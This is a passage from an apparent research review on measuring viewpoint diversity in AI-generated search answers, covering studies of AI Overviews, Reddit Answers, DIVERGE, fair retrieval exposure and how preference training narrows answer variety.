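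More seriously, embeddings are poor at detecting disagreement. In an example from Wright and colleagues, a sentence stating that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and one stating that he is not have a similarity of 0.94 out of 1, so the measure scores a contradiction as near-repetition. Snippets can also differ in meaning while taking the same side. Aral and colleagues' result is good evidence that overviews stay closer to one subject, but weak evidence that they leave out opposing views.

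### Asking the same question again

A score from a single run is also reliable only if the system would give much the same answer next time. Kirsten and colleagues tested this on 209 yes-or-no questions from conversations with ChatGPT. They asked the five generative systems each question, repeated it five minutes later and again after 24 hours, and had a judge model label every answer as affirmative, negative or mixed. Where they could, they set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. The table shows how often the label changed.

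| System | After five minutes | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with optional search | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-4o Search | 16% | 17% |
| AI Overviews | 17% | 16% |
| Sonar | 27% | 28% |

AI Overviews correctly answered no when asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, but answered yes five minutes later and again the next day.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions. The researchers kept a question only if another model, Qwen3, gave "yes" a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, which selects for questions that are hard for models to answer yes or no. The rates also include changes from "affirmative" to "mixed" and any errors by the judge. Users can't set the temperature of AI Overviews or GPT-4o Search, so a second round of tests at default settings repeated the first for those two. The five-minute rate for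 AI Overviews was 11% in the second round and 17% in the first, so differences of a few points between systems mean little.

The system that seldom searched was the most stable, which suggests that changes in retrieved sources cause some of the variation. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment. Of all the sources that appeared in either run, 78% appeared in both for Google's list, 66% for AI Overviews and 46% for Gemini. Trivial edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", also changed the sources in overviews more than those in lists. Over two months, Kirsten and colleagues found that sources overlapped by 45% for the list and 18% for overviews. Yet coverage of concepts barely changed, so a system can replace most of its sources and still write an equally broad answer.

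Different sources explain only part of the variation in generated answers. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 responses from the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. They ran each of 200 prompts 50 times per system in each of two countries. Each prompt called for a list, such as five robot vacuum cleaners suited to homes with pets. Two responses to the same prompt shared 60% of their items on average and named a different item first 32% of the time. Even when two ChatGPT responses came from the same search query and cited the same sites, their lists differed somewhat.

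Grossman and colleagues found that overviews with similar sources had similar wording, with a correlation of 0.62. But they compared pairs of responses across many different queries, and some queries may produce both stable sources and stable text. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared responses to a single prompt and found that those sharing more sources were only slightly more alike.

Two findings from their study are relevant to viewpoint diversity, although it has no ranked lists for comparison and doesn't measure stance. First, responses to subjective prompts varied more than responses to objective ones. Agreement between runs was about 0.2 higher for objective prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list. A disputed question is likely to resemble the subjective prompts, so an evaluator should expect its answers to vary too.

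Switching to another system changed the answer more than asking the same system again, especially for open-ended prompts. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini listed Kambala first in all their responses, but Perplexity never mentioned it. Results from one system therefore can't be assumed to represent generated answers in general.

An evaluator also needs more runs than most studies have used. If V3 appears in four of eight answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%. If it appears in 25 of 50, the range narrows to about 37% to 63%. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues similarly found that when two items competed closely for first place, eight runs identified the more frequent one only about half the time.

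Variation between runs adds a kind of diversity, but it is closer to distributional pluralism than to Overton pluralism and doesn't help a person who asks only once.

### Ten labels against one

Kirsten and colleagues used the same yes-or-no questions to compare generated answers with ranked search results. Across the generative systems, the judge labelled 55% of answers affirmative, 19% negative and 26% mixed. They also had each of the top ten search results labelled separately, and all ten had the same label for only 16% of the questions. They conclude that a generated answer resolves the disagreement found across a list of results into one position.

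The comparison is lopsided because a single answer gets only one label and so always counts as unanimous, while a list of ten results counts as divided if even one differs. If each result independently had an 83% chance of matching the majority, all ten would match 16% of the time (0.83 to the tenth power). The 16% figure could therefore come from lists that average fewer than two dissenting results.

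Some of those exceptions may come from the labeling rather than from dissent. The judge's instructions define "mixed" to include text that takes no position, so a single snippet that doesn't address the question makes a list count as divided even if the other nine agree. The judge will also mislabel some snippets, and with ten labels per question, even a small error rate would make many unanimous lists look divided.

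A fairer test would compare ten results with ten answers to the same question. Kirsten and colleagues didn't run one, but their repeat runs allow a rough estimate. Assume that a system gives each question one of two labels, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. Two runs then differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and ten runs all agree with probability *p*¹⁰ + (1 − *p*)¹⁰. If *p* is the same for every question, Sonar's five-minute rate of 27% corresponds to a *p* of 0.84, and ten answers would all agree 17% of the time. If the changes were instead concentrated in very unstable questions, the figure could be as high as 46%. For GPT-4o with optional search, the same calculation gives 62% to 82%.

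By this estimate, ten answers from Sonar might be almost as divided as ten search results, while ten from GPT-4o would be much more uniform. Search results still have an advantage for an individual reader, who can see all ten at once but normally sees only one generated answer.

Disagreement among the results isn't always useful, either. One question, whether Soria borders Navarre, has a right answer. Another, whether K-pop songs now rarely have full Korean titles, more or less has one too. When the results for such questions mix yes and no, some of the sources are wrong. To learn about viewpoints, an evaluator would need to repeat the test on questions of value, label irrelevant snippets separately and count the lists that contain both a clear yes and a clear no.

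### Answers that take a side

Grossman and colleagues used disputed questions, such as whether militaries should use robots or whether governments should restrict meat consumption to limit global warming. They found that 33.4% of AI Overviews took a stance on these questions, compared with 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither figure includes their separate queries about named politicians.

They judged stance by the opening reply alone, so an overview that avoided "yes" and "no" but argued for a single position might not count as taking a stance. The measure describes the part of an answer that people are most likely to read, but not the range of viewpoints the whole answer covers.

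The gap between the two systems is surprising because, as Grossman and colleagues note, Google builds its overviews with a lightweight Gemini model similar to the one they tested. The difference may come from how Google instructs or tunes the model for overviews. An overview has to be short and sit at the top of a results page, which favors a direct reply, while a chatbot has more room to begin by explaining that people disagree. If instructions or tuning explain the gap, a developer could remove many one-sided openings without changing the underlying model.

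Ranked lists have no equivalent figure, and it isn't obvious what one would be. The closest is probably the share of first-ranked snippets that take a side. A list whose top result argued for restricting meat would make much the same first impression as an overview that began with "Yes", except that the reader would see the argument as one site's opinion.

Kirsten and colleagues' judge rated 74% of answers across the five systems as taking a side, a much larger share than in the other study. The results don't contradict each other, because Kirsten and colleagues' judge considered the whole answer and many of their questions were factual, where the reader wants a plain yes or no. In both studies, a system that took sides on questions of fact but not on questions of value would be doing well, and neither study separates the two kinds of question.

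An answer worded too confidently can also hide disagreement. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of answers to 11,000 real search queries. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text from GPT-4o mini without web search, 1.5% with web search, and 1.0% of the text in AI Overviews. They report that hedging fell by up to 60% while confident language was preserved.

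The paper's own figures show only a slight shift in the balance between tentative and certain words. Both kinds became rarer, with words that express certainty falling from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with search and 0.5% in overviews. There were 2.5 tentative words for every certain one without search, about 2.1 with search and 2.0 in overviews. The queries were also mostly requests for facts, and hedging is less warranted when a system has just looked up the fact. Counting such words is a poor test for disputed questions, because a sentence such as "Critics argue that captivity harms animals" makes the disagreement clear without a tentative word.

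### Party mentions before elections

In one comparison, the generated answers looked more balanced than the ranked search results. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, studied the weeks before the 2024 elections to the European Parliament and the US presidency. They used automated browsers to collect about 4,360 first pages of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo for neutral queries such as "european parliament parties". They also collected 205 answers from Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, and counted how often each party, politician or political issue appeared in the results and answers.

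In the five European countries studied, all four search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. On Google, the radical right's share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. On ChatGPT, its share of mentions was also above its share in the polls, but not above its share of media coverage.

In the United States, the systems differed mainly in which election issues they mentioned. Of the Google results that named an issue, 83% named one that mattered more to Republican voters. The share was 62% when the economy was excluded. The other search engines were more balanced, so Google's skew is not a property of ranked lists in general. ChatGPT's mentions were closer to the importance that voters gave each issue in surveys.

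Counting mentions is a crude way to measure viewpoints. Damião and colleagues did not measure tone, so a headline warning of the rise of the radical right counts the same as one promoting it. They defend this choice by citing research that found visibility affects votes regardless of tone. That may justify counting mentions in a study of electoral influence, but it doesn't show that readers saw one side's arguments more often than the other's.

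The comparison between chatbot answers and search results is weaker than the comparison among search engines. The researchers analyzed the full text of the answers but only the headlines and web addresses of the search results. They had about 20 times as many pages of results as answers, and they excluded questions that the chatbots refused to answer, although a refusal gives the reader no viewpoints. The search engines received "most important issues US elections 2024", while one of the chatbot prompts was "What issues should I care the most about during American elections?" This difference in wording may explain some of the apparent balance in the answers.

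## Finding where viewpoints are lost between search and answer

An answer can get a low coverage score because the system never found a page on the missing viewpoint, or because the model read one and left it out. To find out which step to fix, an evaluator can score coverage against the same reference set at four points: the documents the system retrieves, the text it passes to the model, the pages the answer cites, and the answer itself.

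### Scoring each stage

Suppose a system retrieves 20 pages about zoos, passes the best five to the model, and returns the familiar answer that covers V1, V2 and V3.

| Stage | Viewpoints present | Coverage | What to suspect if coverage falls here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pages retrieved | V1 to V5 | 1.0 | The search query, or a gap in the collection |
| Five pages passed to the model | V1 to V4 | 0.8 | The re-ranker, or the limit on how much the model reads |
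| Pages cited | V1 to V4 | 0.8 | The step that chooses which pages to link |
| Text of the answer | V1 to V3 | 0.6 | The model, its instructions or a length limit |

V5 disappears when the system cuts 20 pages to five, so either the re-ranker (the software that puts the retrieved pages in order) or the cut-off is at fault. V4 disappears when the model writes the answer. The answer links to the page that argues for sanctuaries, but only for a figure on how many elephants live in zoos. A developer who saw only the final score of 0.6 might blame the model for both omissions, although V5 never reached the model.

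If the 20 pages had lacked V5, the next step would be to check whether the collection contained it. Chen and Choi's pools of 100 passages usually held the perspectives that the top five lacked, which suggests that viewpoints are often lost when many passages are cut to a few.

Two stages can have equal scores even when their viewpoints differ. If the text had dropped V4 but added V5 from the model's memory, coverage would have stayed at 0.8. The evaluator should therefore record which viewpoints are present as well as how many. Some systems write the text first and attach links afterwards. In those systems, the cited pages aren't an intermediate stage between search and text, and the text can contain a viewpoint that none of them contains.

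An early loss can hide a later one. None of the five pages given to the model covered V5, so the table doesn't show whether the model would have left V5 out anyway. The evaluator can test this by adding a page on V5 by hand and running the model again. If the answer still omits V5, a better re-ranker won't fix the omission.

Judge models also produce more false matches at the early stages, which contain much more text. A false-match rate of 0.8% per claim is tolerable in a short answer, but across 20 web pages with 500 claims in total, an absent viewpoint would have a 98% chance of at least one false match if the errors were independent. The judge would then report nearly full coverage for any large set of pages, and the answering model would appear to drop viewpoints that the pages never contained. It is safer to label the retrieved text passage by passage and have a person confirm at least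 one passage for each viewpoint.

People outside the company that runs a system can usually see only the answer and the pages it cites. They have to infer the rest, for example by repeating a query and comparing the results.

### What Reddit Answers retrieves and selects

Reddit Answers is a search assistant that writes replies from Reddit posts and comments. It is unusually easy to audit because anyone can collect both the comments it used and those it left out. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) took 10,000 queries from posts in 20 communities where people ask for advice on subjects such as money, health, law and family. They submitted each query three times, which gave 30,000 answers, and collected the full discussions behind those answers, which contained 14.68 million comments.

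For queries from the ten larger communities, two runs drew on exactly the same posts 41.8% of the time. The two answers were nearly identical in 89.6% of those cases, but in only one of the 8,657 pairs where the posts differed. For queries from the ten smaller communities, the answers were nearly identical in 74.8% of cases when the posts matched and 0.01% when they didn't. Almost all the variation between runs therefore came from retrieval.

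Two texts counted as "nearly identical" only if the similarity between their embeddings was above 0.99. Typical similarity across all pairs of runs was still 0.91, compared with 0.33 for answers to different queries from the same community. Retrieval clearly determines the wording of an answer, but answers with different wording might contain the same viewpoints, and the audit didn't label viewpoints. The result may not apply to other systems, since Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that ChatGPT's lists differed somewhat even when the search query and cited sites were the same.

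Goyal and colleagues then compared the comments selected by Reddit Answers with others in the same discussion. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means a feature made selection more likely. For features measured on a scale, the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation.

| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio for selection |
|---|---|
| Higher score than others in the discussion | 2.88 |
| Contains a link to another site | 2.25 |
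| Replies directly to the original post | 1.97 |
| Longer | 1.79 |
| More formal | 1.49 |
| More language of personal experience | 0.79 |
| Marked by Reddit as controversial | 0.74 |

Moderators' official notices were almost never selected. Apart from that, the best predictor of selection was a comment's score, roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. Its odds ratio of 2.88 would raise a 5% chance of selection to about 13%. The median selected comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its discussion, compared with 45% for the median unselected comment. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected.

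These are associations, and upvotes partly reflect quality, so some of the effect may come from the system selecting good answers. The results for score, formality and personal experience held up when the researchers looked only at direct replies to the post. But a comment with a negative score might be a minority opinion, bad advice or an insult, and only omitting the minority opinion reduces viewpoint diversity. The audit gives good reason to expect that Reddit Answers drops unpopular views when people vote by agreement, but it did not measure how often that happens.

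Popularity also affected which posts the system retrieved. A model wrote each query from a real post, so that post was known to be relevant. The system retrieved it for 35.7% of queries from the larger communities and 42.6% from the smaller ones. In the larger communities, the odds of retrieving it rose by 24% for each increase of about 2.7 times in the post's score. Only 5% of the posts the system retrieved were closer in meaning to the query than the original post was, although that comparison favors the original because the query was based on it.

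The same technique would work for viewpoints. An evaluator could take a page known to argue for V5, write a neutral question that the page answers, and check whether the system retrieves it.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that a better model can't recover a perspective that the system never retrieved. This holds for systems that must write only from retrieved text, but other models can also draw on memory. GPT-4o did so in Kirsten and colleagues' comparison, covering most of the concepts although it seldom searched.

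### From the cited pages to the text

A model can also read and cite a page but use little of it. Huang and colleagues tested this in a study of 11,000 queries that compared Google's ranked list, AI Overviews, and GPT-4o mini with and without web search. For 1,100 queries each to AI Overviews and GPT-4o mini with web search, the two systems that write from sources, they split the answer into claims, fetched the cited pages and cut them into passages of about 100 words. An entailment model then estimated how likely each page was to support the answer's claims.

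If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the average probability for page *k*, and *p̄* is the average over all *K* pages cited for the query, the unevenness of the answer is

$$\text{EC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_k-\bar p|$$

Two pages with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would give 0.2, and equal use of every page would give 0. The average was 0.164 for GPT-4o mini with search and 0.177 for AI Overviews, so the two systems were about equally uneven. They also used similar types of pages more than others. The next table shows how far pages of each type were above or below the average for their query, in percentage points.

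| Type of cited page | GPT-4o mini with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| More than 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 |
| Fewer than 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 |
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 |
| Social media and forums | hardly any cited | −22.1 |

Answers cite Wikipedia heavily compared with the other pages they cite, but Google's ranked list included it for 81% of queries, more often than either system cited it.

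The effect of page length may come partly from the measure. The score probably uses the best-matching passage for each claim, so a longer page has more chances to match. A typical page supported about half of an answer's claims, which would hardly be possible if the score averaged all its passages.

The figure for social media needs similar care. Xu and colleagues left social media sites out of their own fact-checking because these sites often require a login and block automated visitors. If Huang's software received only a login notice or part of a discussion, the page would look short and unused even if Google's system had read all of it. Also, nobody checked the entailment model's decisions against human labels.

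The finding on tone is the most relevant to viewpoints. Pages that criticize something are more likely to be negative in tone, so an answer that makes less use of negative pages might cite critics of zoos but barely present their arguments. Most of the queries asked for facts, so the study doesn't show that this happens on disputed questions. But the finding gives evaluators a reason to compare the cited and text stages separately for each side's viewpoints.

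The reported drop of up to 60% in hedging comes from comparing AI Overviews with GPT-4o mini answering from memory, not with the cited pages, so it doesn't measure changes made at the writing stage. Goyal and colleagues compared answers with their sources on 1,000 queries. Hedging words were 17% more common in Reddit Answers than in the comments it quoted, and words that express certainty were 14% less common. At least in that system, the writing stage made the text more tentative.

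Personal testimony, by contrast, almost vanished. "I", "me" and similar words made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but 0.06% of those in the answers. A viewpoint can survive this change. "Some former keepers say the animals were distressed" still gives a reason for closing zoos, but it tells the reader less about who is speaking and how they know. Reddit Answers was already less likely to select comments about personal experience, so reasons of that kind are weakened both when comments are selected and when the answer is written.

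### Why many sources need not mean many viewpoints

An evaluator can't use the ranked list as a stand-in for the documents retrieved for an AI Overview, because the two share too few sources. Grossman and colleagues measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.18, so an overview and a list with about nine sources each have roughly three in common. On debate questions it was 0.24. Repeated runs of the same system overlapped far more, so random variation explains only part of the difference.

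Low overlap also occurs between ranked lists. On rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives more weight to sources near the top, Google's overviews and its ranked list scored 0.23, while the ranked lists from Google and Bing scored 0.14.

Xu and colleagues found what seems to be much more overlap, with just over 70% of cited domains appearing on the first page of results. But they matched domains rather than individual pages, so two different YouTube videos count as a match. They also counted about 32 links per results page, half of them to social and video platforms. Only 48% of the cited domains were among the first ten links.

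New sources do not necessarily add new viewpoints. Suppose an answer about zoos cites eight pages from eight sites, and every page supports V1. If the answer uses the pages equally, its effective number of sources is eight, but its effective number of viewpoints is one. This is a plausible result, because news sites often carry the same agency story and a search for one proposition tends to return passages that agree with it. An answer based on a single encyclopedia article could cover all five viewpoints.

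Citations can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner. The overview named Paul and cited several sources, but the only one that supported the claim was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

Studies disagree about whether AI Overviews cite a wider variety of sites than the ranked list does. Aral and colleagues found that overviews link to the 1,000 most popular sites more often than the list does. Grossman and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction, with those sites providing 36.5% of the overviews' sources and 37.8% of the list's. The two teams used different popularity rankings and queries. Xu and colleagues found that the five most common sites accounted for 20% of citations in overviews and 47% of links on the first page. These figures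 measure the variety of sites, not of viewpoints. A system that replaced a national newspaper with five small blogs that agree with it would score better on every measure of source variety without adding a viewpoint.

Reddit Answers can use a wide range of sources and still lose viewpoints when it selects comments. A typical answer draws on about seven communities, but within each discussion the system mostly picks the highest-scoring comments, so a reader may get only the most popular opinion from each community.

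### Exposure when a model does the reading

In a ranked list, a page and its viewpoint get the same exposure, because a reader has to look at the page to find the viewpoint. In a generated answer, the page and its viewpoint can get different amounts of exposure.

| What happens to the page | Exposure for the source | Exposure for its viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The answer presents its viewpoint and links to it | A link | Yes |
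| The answer links to it only for a background fact | A link | None |
| The answer uses its argument without a link | None | Yes |
| The model reads it and uses nothing | None | None |

A link gives its source little exposure if few people click it, and Chapekis and colleagues found clicks on cited sources in about 1% of visits. Grossman and colleagues also note that an AI Overview shows three sources automatically and hides the rest until the reader asks for them. Any source after the third therefore gets almost no exposure, even when its argument fills half the answer.

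Outside researchers can't easily tell when an AI system has used a page without linking to it. In Xu and colleagues' data, 7.0% of claims in AI Overviews appeared in none of the cited text the researchers could collect. These claims might come from an uncited page, from the model's memory or from a cited social media page that the software couldn't read. Excluding every overview that cited such a social media page still leaves about 2.7% of all claims unexplained. Some of those involve weather reports and similar pages that had changed by the time the researchers fetched them.

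The relevant column depends on whose interest is at stake. A publisher or campaign group wants exposure as a source, while a reader who wants to know the arguments needs exposure for the viewpoints. This follows Singh and Joachims's distinction between fairness to the items in a ranking and diversity for the searcher.

*Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2024) adapts exposure to systems where search results go first to a model. People's attention falls gradually as they move down a ranking, but a model given the top five documents can use all five and none of the rest. The paper therefore assigns an exposure of 1 to each of the top *k* documents and 0 to every other document. In its example, four companies' pages about running shoes are equally relevant, but the model receives only the top two. A fixed ranking always supplies the same two pages, so the other two companies never appear in an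 answer.

Their remedy is to vary the ranking from one request to the next. If *s<sub>d</sub>* is document *d*'s retrieval score, the probability of picking it for the next place is

$$p(d) = \frac{\exp(s_d^{\alpha})}{\sum_{d'}\exp(s_{d'}^{\alpha})}$$

where the sum covers the documents not yet placed. With α at 0 the order is random, and with a high α it is almost always the same. To measure disparity, they average each document's exposure over many rankings and add up the squares. Always using the same two shoe pages gives 1² + 1² = 2. Giving each of the four an average exposure of 0.5 gives 4 × 0.5² = 1, which is the minimum.

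In one study, researchers tested 12 combinations of retrieval system and model on seven tasks in which the model adapts its output to one person's documents, such as a journalist's past articles. For each request, they sampled 100 rankings and gave the model the top five documents from each. On the task with news articles, the least random rankings led to output at least as good as the fixed ranking did for all 12 combinations, but the improvement was statistically significant for only two. Near-random rankings made the output significantly worse for all 12, by 0.05 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is the best result observed. Moderate variation in the ranking therefore seems to do little harm, perhaps because the highest-scoring documents sometimes contain distracting material.

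Fairer retrieval usually led to fairer use of sources in the output. It also reduced the number of documents the output drew on, and when only a few documents were useful, the model relied heavily on them. Evaluators therefore can't assume that fair exposure in retrieval will lead to fair use of sources in the generated text.

There is good reason to doubt that the result on quality would hold for web search. On the news task, 31% of the documents were useful, so a random swap often replaced one useful document with another, whereas most web pages are irrelevant to any given question. The models were also small and old by current standards. Finally, a document counted as used only if it supported the whole output. A page that argues only for V3 could not support an answer that presents V1, V2 and V3, so an evaluator would have to test each claim separately.

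Varying the ranking also has the same weakness as probabilistic rankings in ordinary search. If V4 and V5 alternated in the last of the five places, anyone who asked only once would still miss one of them.

### Searching for the missing viewpoint

Retrieving more varied documents may do little to diversify answers if the model writes much the same answer from them. In *DIVERGE*, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) tested this on 100 open-ended questions from each of two collections, including IssueBench, which covers political and social issues. They generated ten answers to each question with each of four models. They measured diversity as the share of claims in the ten answers that don't repeat another claim.

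Ordinary RAG produced less varied answers than the same models did without retrieval. Re-ranking for variety, shuffling the documents and searching with several versions of the question made only a small difference. This suggests that the model is more responsible for the loss of variety than the retrieval system.

Wright and colleagues found the opposite, that retrieval raised the diversity of claims by about 70%. Differences in method explain much of the disagreement. Wright's team worded its requests in 200 different ways and counted distinct claims. Hu's team measured the proportion of claims that were distinct, and it asked the same question ten times, so its answers probably drew on many of the same pages.

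DIVERGE, which Hu and colleagues propose, searches for one viewpoint at a time. It writes a first answer in the usual way and has the model list the viewpoints in it. The model then names a missing viewpoint and writes a search query for it. A re-ranker picks pages that are relevant to that query but unlike those already used. The model writes a new answer from that viewpoint and revises it to make sure it still addresses the original question. The system repeats these steps until it has ten answers.

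The table gives results for GPT-5.1 on IssueBench. The costs are averages over GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, apparently measured on the other collection of questions, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Share of claims that are distinct | Quality, out of 5 | Cost of ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers from memory | 0.427 | 4.920 | $0.120 |
| Ordinary RAG | 0.403 | 4.752 | $0.074 |
| RAG with all three retrieval changes | 0.450 | 4.790 | not reported |
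| One prompt asking for ten answers and their probabilities | 0.773 | 4.802 | $0.012 |
| DIVERGE | 0.751 | 4.848 | $0.175 |

Across all four models and both collections, DIVERGE roughly doubled diversity compared with ten answers from memory, while quality, as scored by a judge model, fell by about 2% on average. Quality fell more on the collection of general questions, by 3% to 5%. DIVERGE costs more than twice as much as ordinary RAG but takes about the same time, around 31 minutes for ten answers, because most of that time is spent searching the web. Ten answers from memory took five and a half minutes.

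The single prompt did slightly better on diversity for about a fifteenth of the cost. But its answers must have been much shorter, since the model's output cost a tenth as much as the output for ten separate answers, and shorter answers are less likely to repeat a claim. With weaker models, the same prompt lowered quality sharply. Qwen3-235B's score on IssueBench fell from 4.29 to 3.32 with the prompt and rose to 4.45 with DIVERGE.

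Distinct claims aren't necessarily distinct viewpoints, and the measure relies on embeddings, which are poor at detecting disagreement. DIVERGE also relies on the model to generate the missing viewpoint, so a view that models tend to omit may never become a search query. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the system may still underrepresent minority perspectives. An evaluator could test this by checking how often DIVERGE generates V5 without help.

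DIVERGE's output is also a set of ten answers, and most of these answers present one viewpoint each. To give a reader all the viewpoints at once, a developer would have to show several answers side by side or have a model merge them. Merging adds another stage where V4 could be lost, so the evaluator would need to score coverage before and after it.

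## Whether training for helpfulness reduces viewpoint diversity

DIVERGE prompts a model for one new viewpoint after another because its answers to a repeated question tend to be similar. Many researchers attribute this similarity to *preference training*, in which a developer tunes a model towards answers that people, or a reward model that predicts their choices, rate higher. Raters usually favor helpful answers, so the worry is that training a model to be helpful also teaches it to leave views out.

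Much of the evidence looks contradictory unless one distinguishes variety across repeated answers from coverage within a single answer. Suppose one model argues for V1 (keep zoos for conservation) half the time and for V3 (close zoos because captivity harms animals) the other half. A second model gives the same answer every time, explaining both views. The first model's answers vary more, but each has a coverage of 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the second model's answer. In the terms of Sorensen and colleagues, the first model is closer to distributional pluralism and the second to Overton pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani make the related point that varied wording or high entropy is not enough to show that a model covers the views people hold.

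### Why training makes repeated answers alike

The loss of variety follows from the usual training objective. The developer collects raters' choices between pairs of answers and uses them to fit a reward model, which gives each answer *a* to a question *x* a score *r(x,a)*. In the standard version, if one answer scores *d* higher than another, raters prefer it with odds of exp(*d*) to 1. A 60-to-40 preference has odds of 1.5 to 1, so the score gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

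Training then looks for the model π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(x,a)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

This is also where Fu and colleagues start in their work on training for pluralism. Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before training, and the second term penalizes the new model for moving away from it, with β setting the size of the penalty. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1, so one adds a multiplier μ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

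$$r(x,a)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}-\beta-\mu=0$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β). If two answers start out equally likely and raters prefer the first by 60 to 40, the trained model gives them in a ratio of 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

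| β | Share of the preferred answer | Share of the other answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 1.85 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 1.09 |

The model gives the two answers in the proportions that raters prefer them only when β = 1. With a smaller penalty, it gives a mildly preferred answer almost every time. This can happen even when the preference has nothing to do with viewpoints. If raters slightly favored an answer arguing for V1 because of its tidier layout, the trained model would almost stop arguing for V3.

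Training amplifies errors in the reward model in the same way. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when answers were similar in overall quality but raters disagreed about them. If a reward model wrongly scores two equally good answers 0.41 apart, training at β = 0.1 turns that error into a 98-to-2 split between them.

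The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and a real run may stop well short of it. The outcome also depends on how the developer scales the rewards and sets β, so the exact percentages are illustrative.

### An answer that gives both sides

Suppose the model can also write a third answer that explains both sides, and that the starting model does so only 2% of the time. The next table shows the optimum at β = 0.1 for two sets of raters. The first set ranks the answer with both sides first, the one for keeping zoos second and the one for closing them last. The second set ranks the answer for keeping zoos first, the one with both sides second and the one for closing them last. In both sets, raters prefer each answer to the next by 60 to 40.

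| | Before training | Raters like both sides best | Raters like "keep" best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for keeping zoos | 49% | 29.7% | 99.9% |
| Argues for closing zoos | 49% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| Explains both sides | 2% | 69.8% | 0.1% |
| Average coverage of the two sides | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Effective number of answers | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

With the first set of raters, the share of answers giving both sides rises from 2% to 70%. At β = 0.05 it would reach 99%, so almost every reader would see both sides even though repeated answers would be nearly identical. With the second set, repeated answers become just as uniform, but hardly any readers see the case for closing zoos. The training method is the same in both cases, so the loss of variety can be predicted mathematically, but the effect on coverage depends on the raters.

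The second set of raters can reject balanced answers without disliking balance. Suppose 60% of raters support zoos, 40% oppose them, and everyone picks whichever answer is closer to their own view. Supporters would then outvote opponents 60 to 40, choosing "keep" over "both sides" and "both sides" over "close". A model trained on these choices would almost never give the balanced answer, even though it is nobody's last choice. Pooling the choices of people who disagree can therefore make a model one-sided even when the majority is modest.

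It is unclear which case is more realistic. Leung and Urminsky's participants found a broad answer about ageing as useful and relevant as a narrower one, which suggests that broader answers needn't lose votes. But ageing probably divides people less than gun control does, and the OvertonBench ratings on gun control may be low partly because raters wanted answers that agreed with them.

### Llama 2 before and after training

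In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) had this distinction in mind when they compared Llama 2, a base model with 7 billion parameters, with Llama 2 Chat, the assistant Meta trained from it. Each model answered 434 short questions on controversial subjects five times. The researchers measured how similar two answers were by the share of word stems they had in common, and had GPT-4 rate the quality of the answers.

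They also tried the base model with a prompt containing a few example conversations, which makes it behave like an assistant without changing the model itself.

| Model | Word overlap between answers | Average words | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.17 | 37 | 2.21 |
| Llama 2 with example conversations | 0.23 | 203 | 4.00 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 4.78 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 98 | 4.37 |

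Training roughly doubled the overlap, so variety across answers fell. GPT-4 also labelled each Llama answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers were a plain yes or no, while most of the chat model's gave both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism, which the derivation predicts if raters like balanced answers.

The study used GPT-4 to check whether training had removed anything useful. GPT-4 rated how fully each chat answer covered the information in the base model's answers, and how helpful the base answers were. Base answers with a lot of information missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, such as replies that went off topic. This is reassuring, but GPT-4 has also had preference training, so it may rate a minority view as unhelpful when the base model expresses it clumsily.

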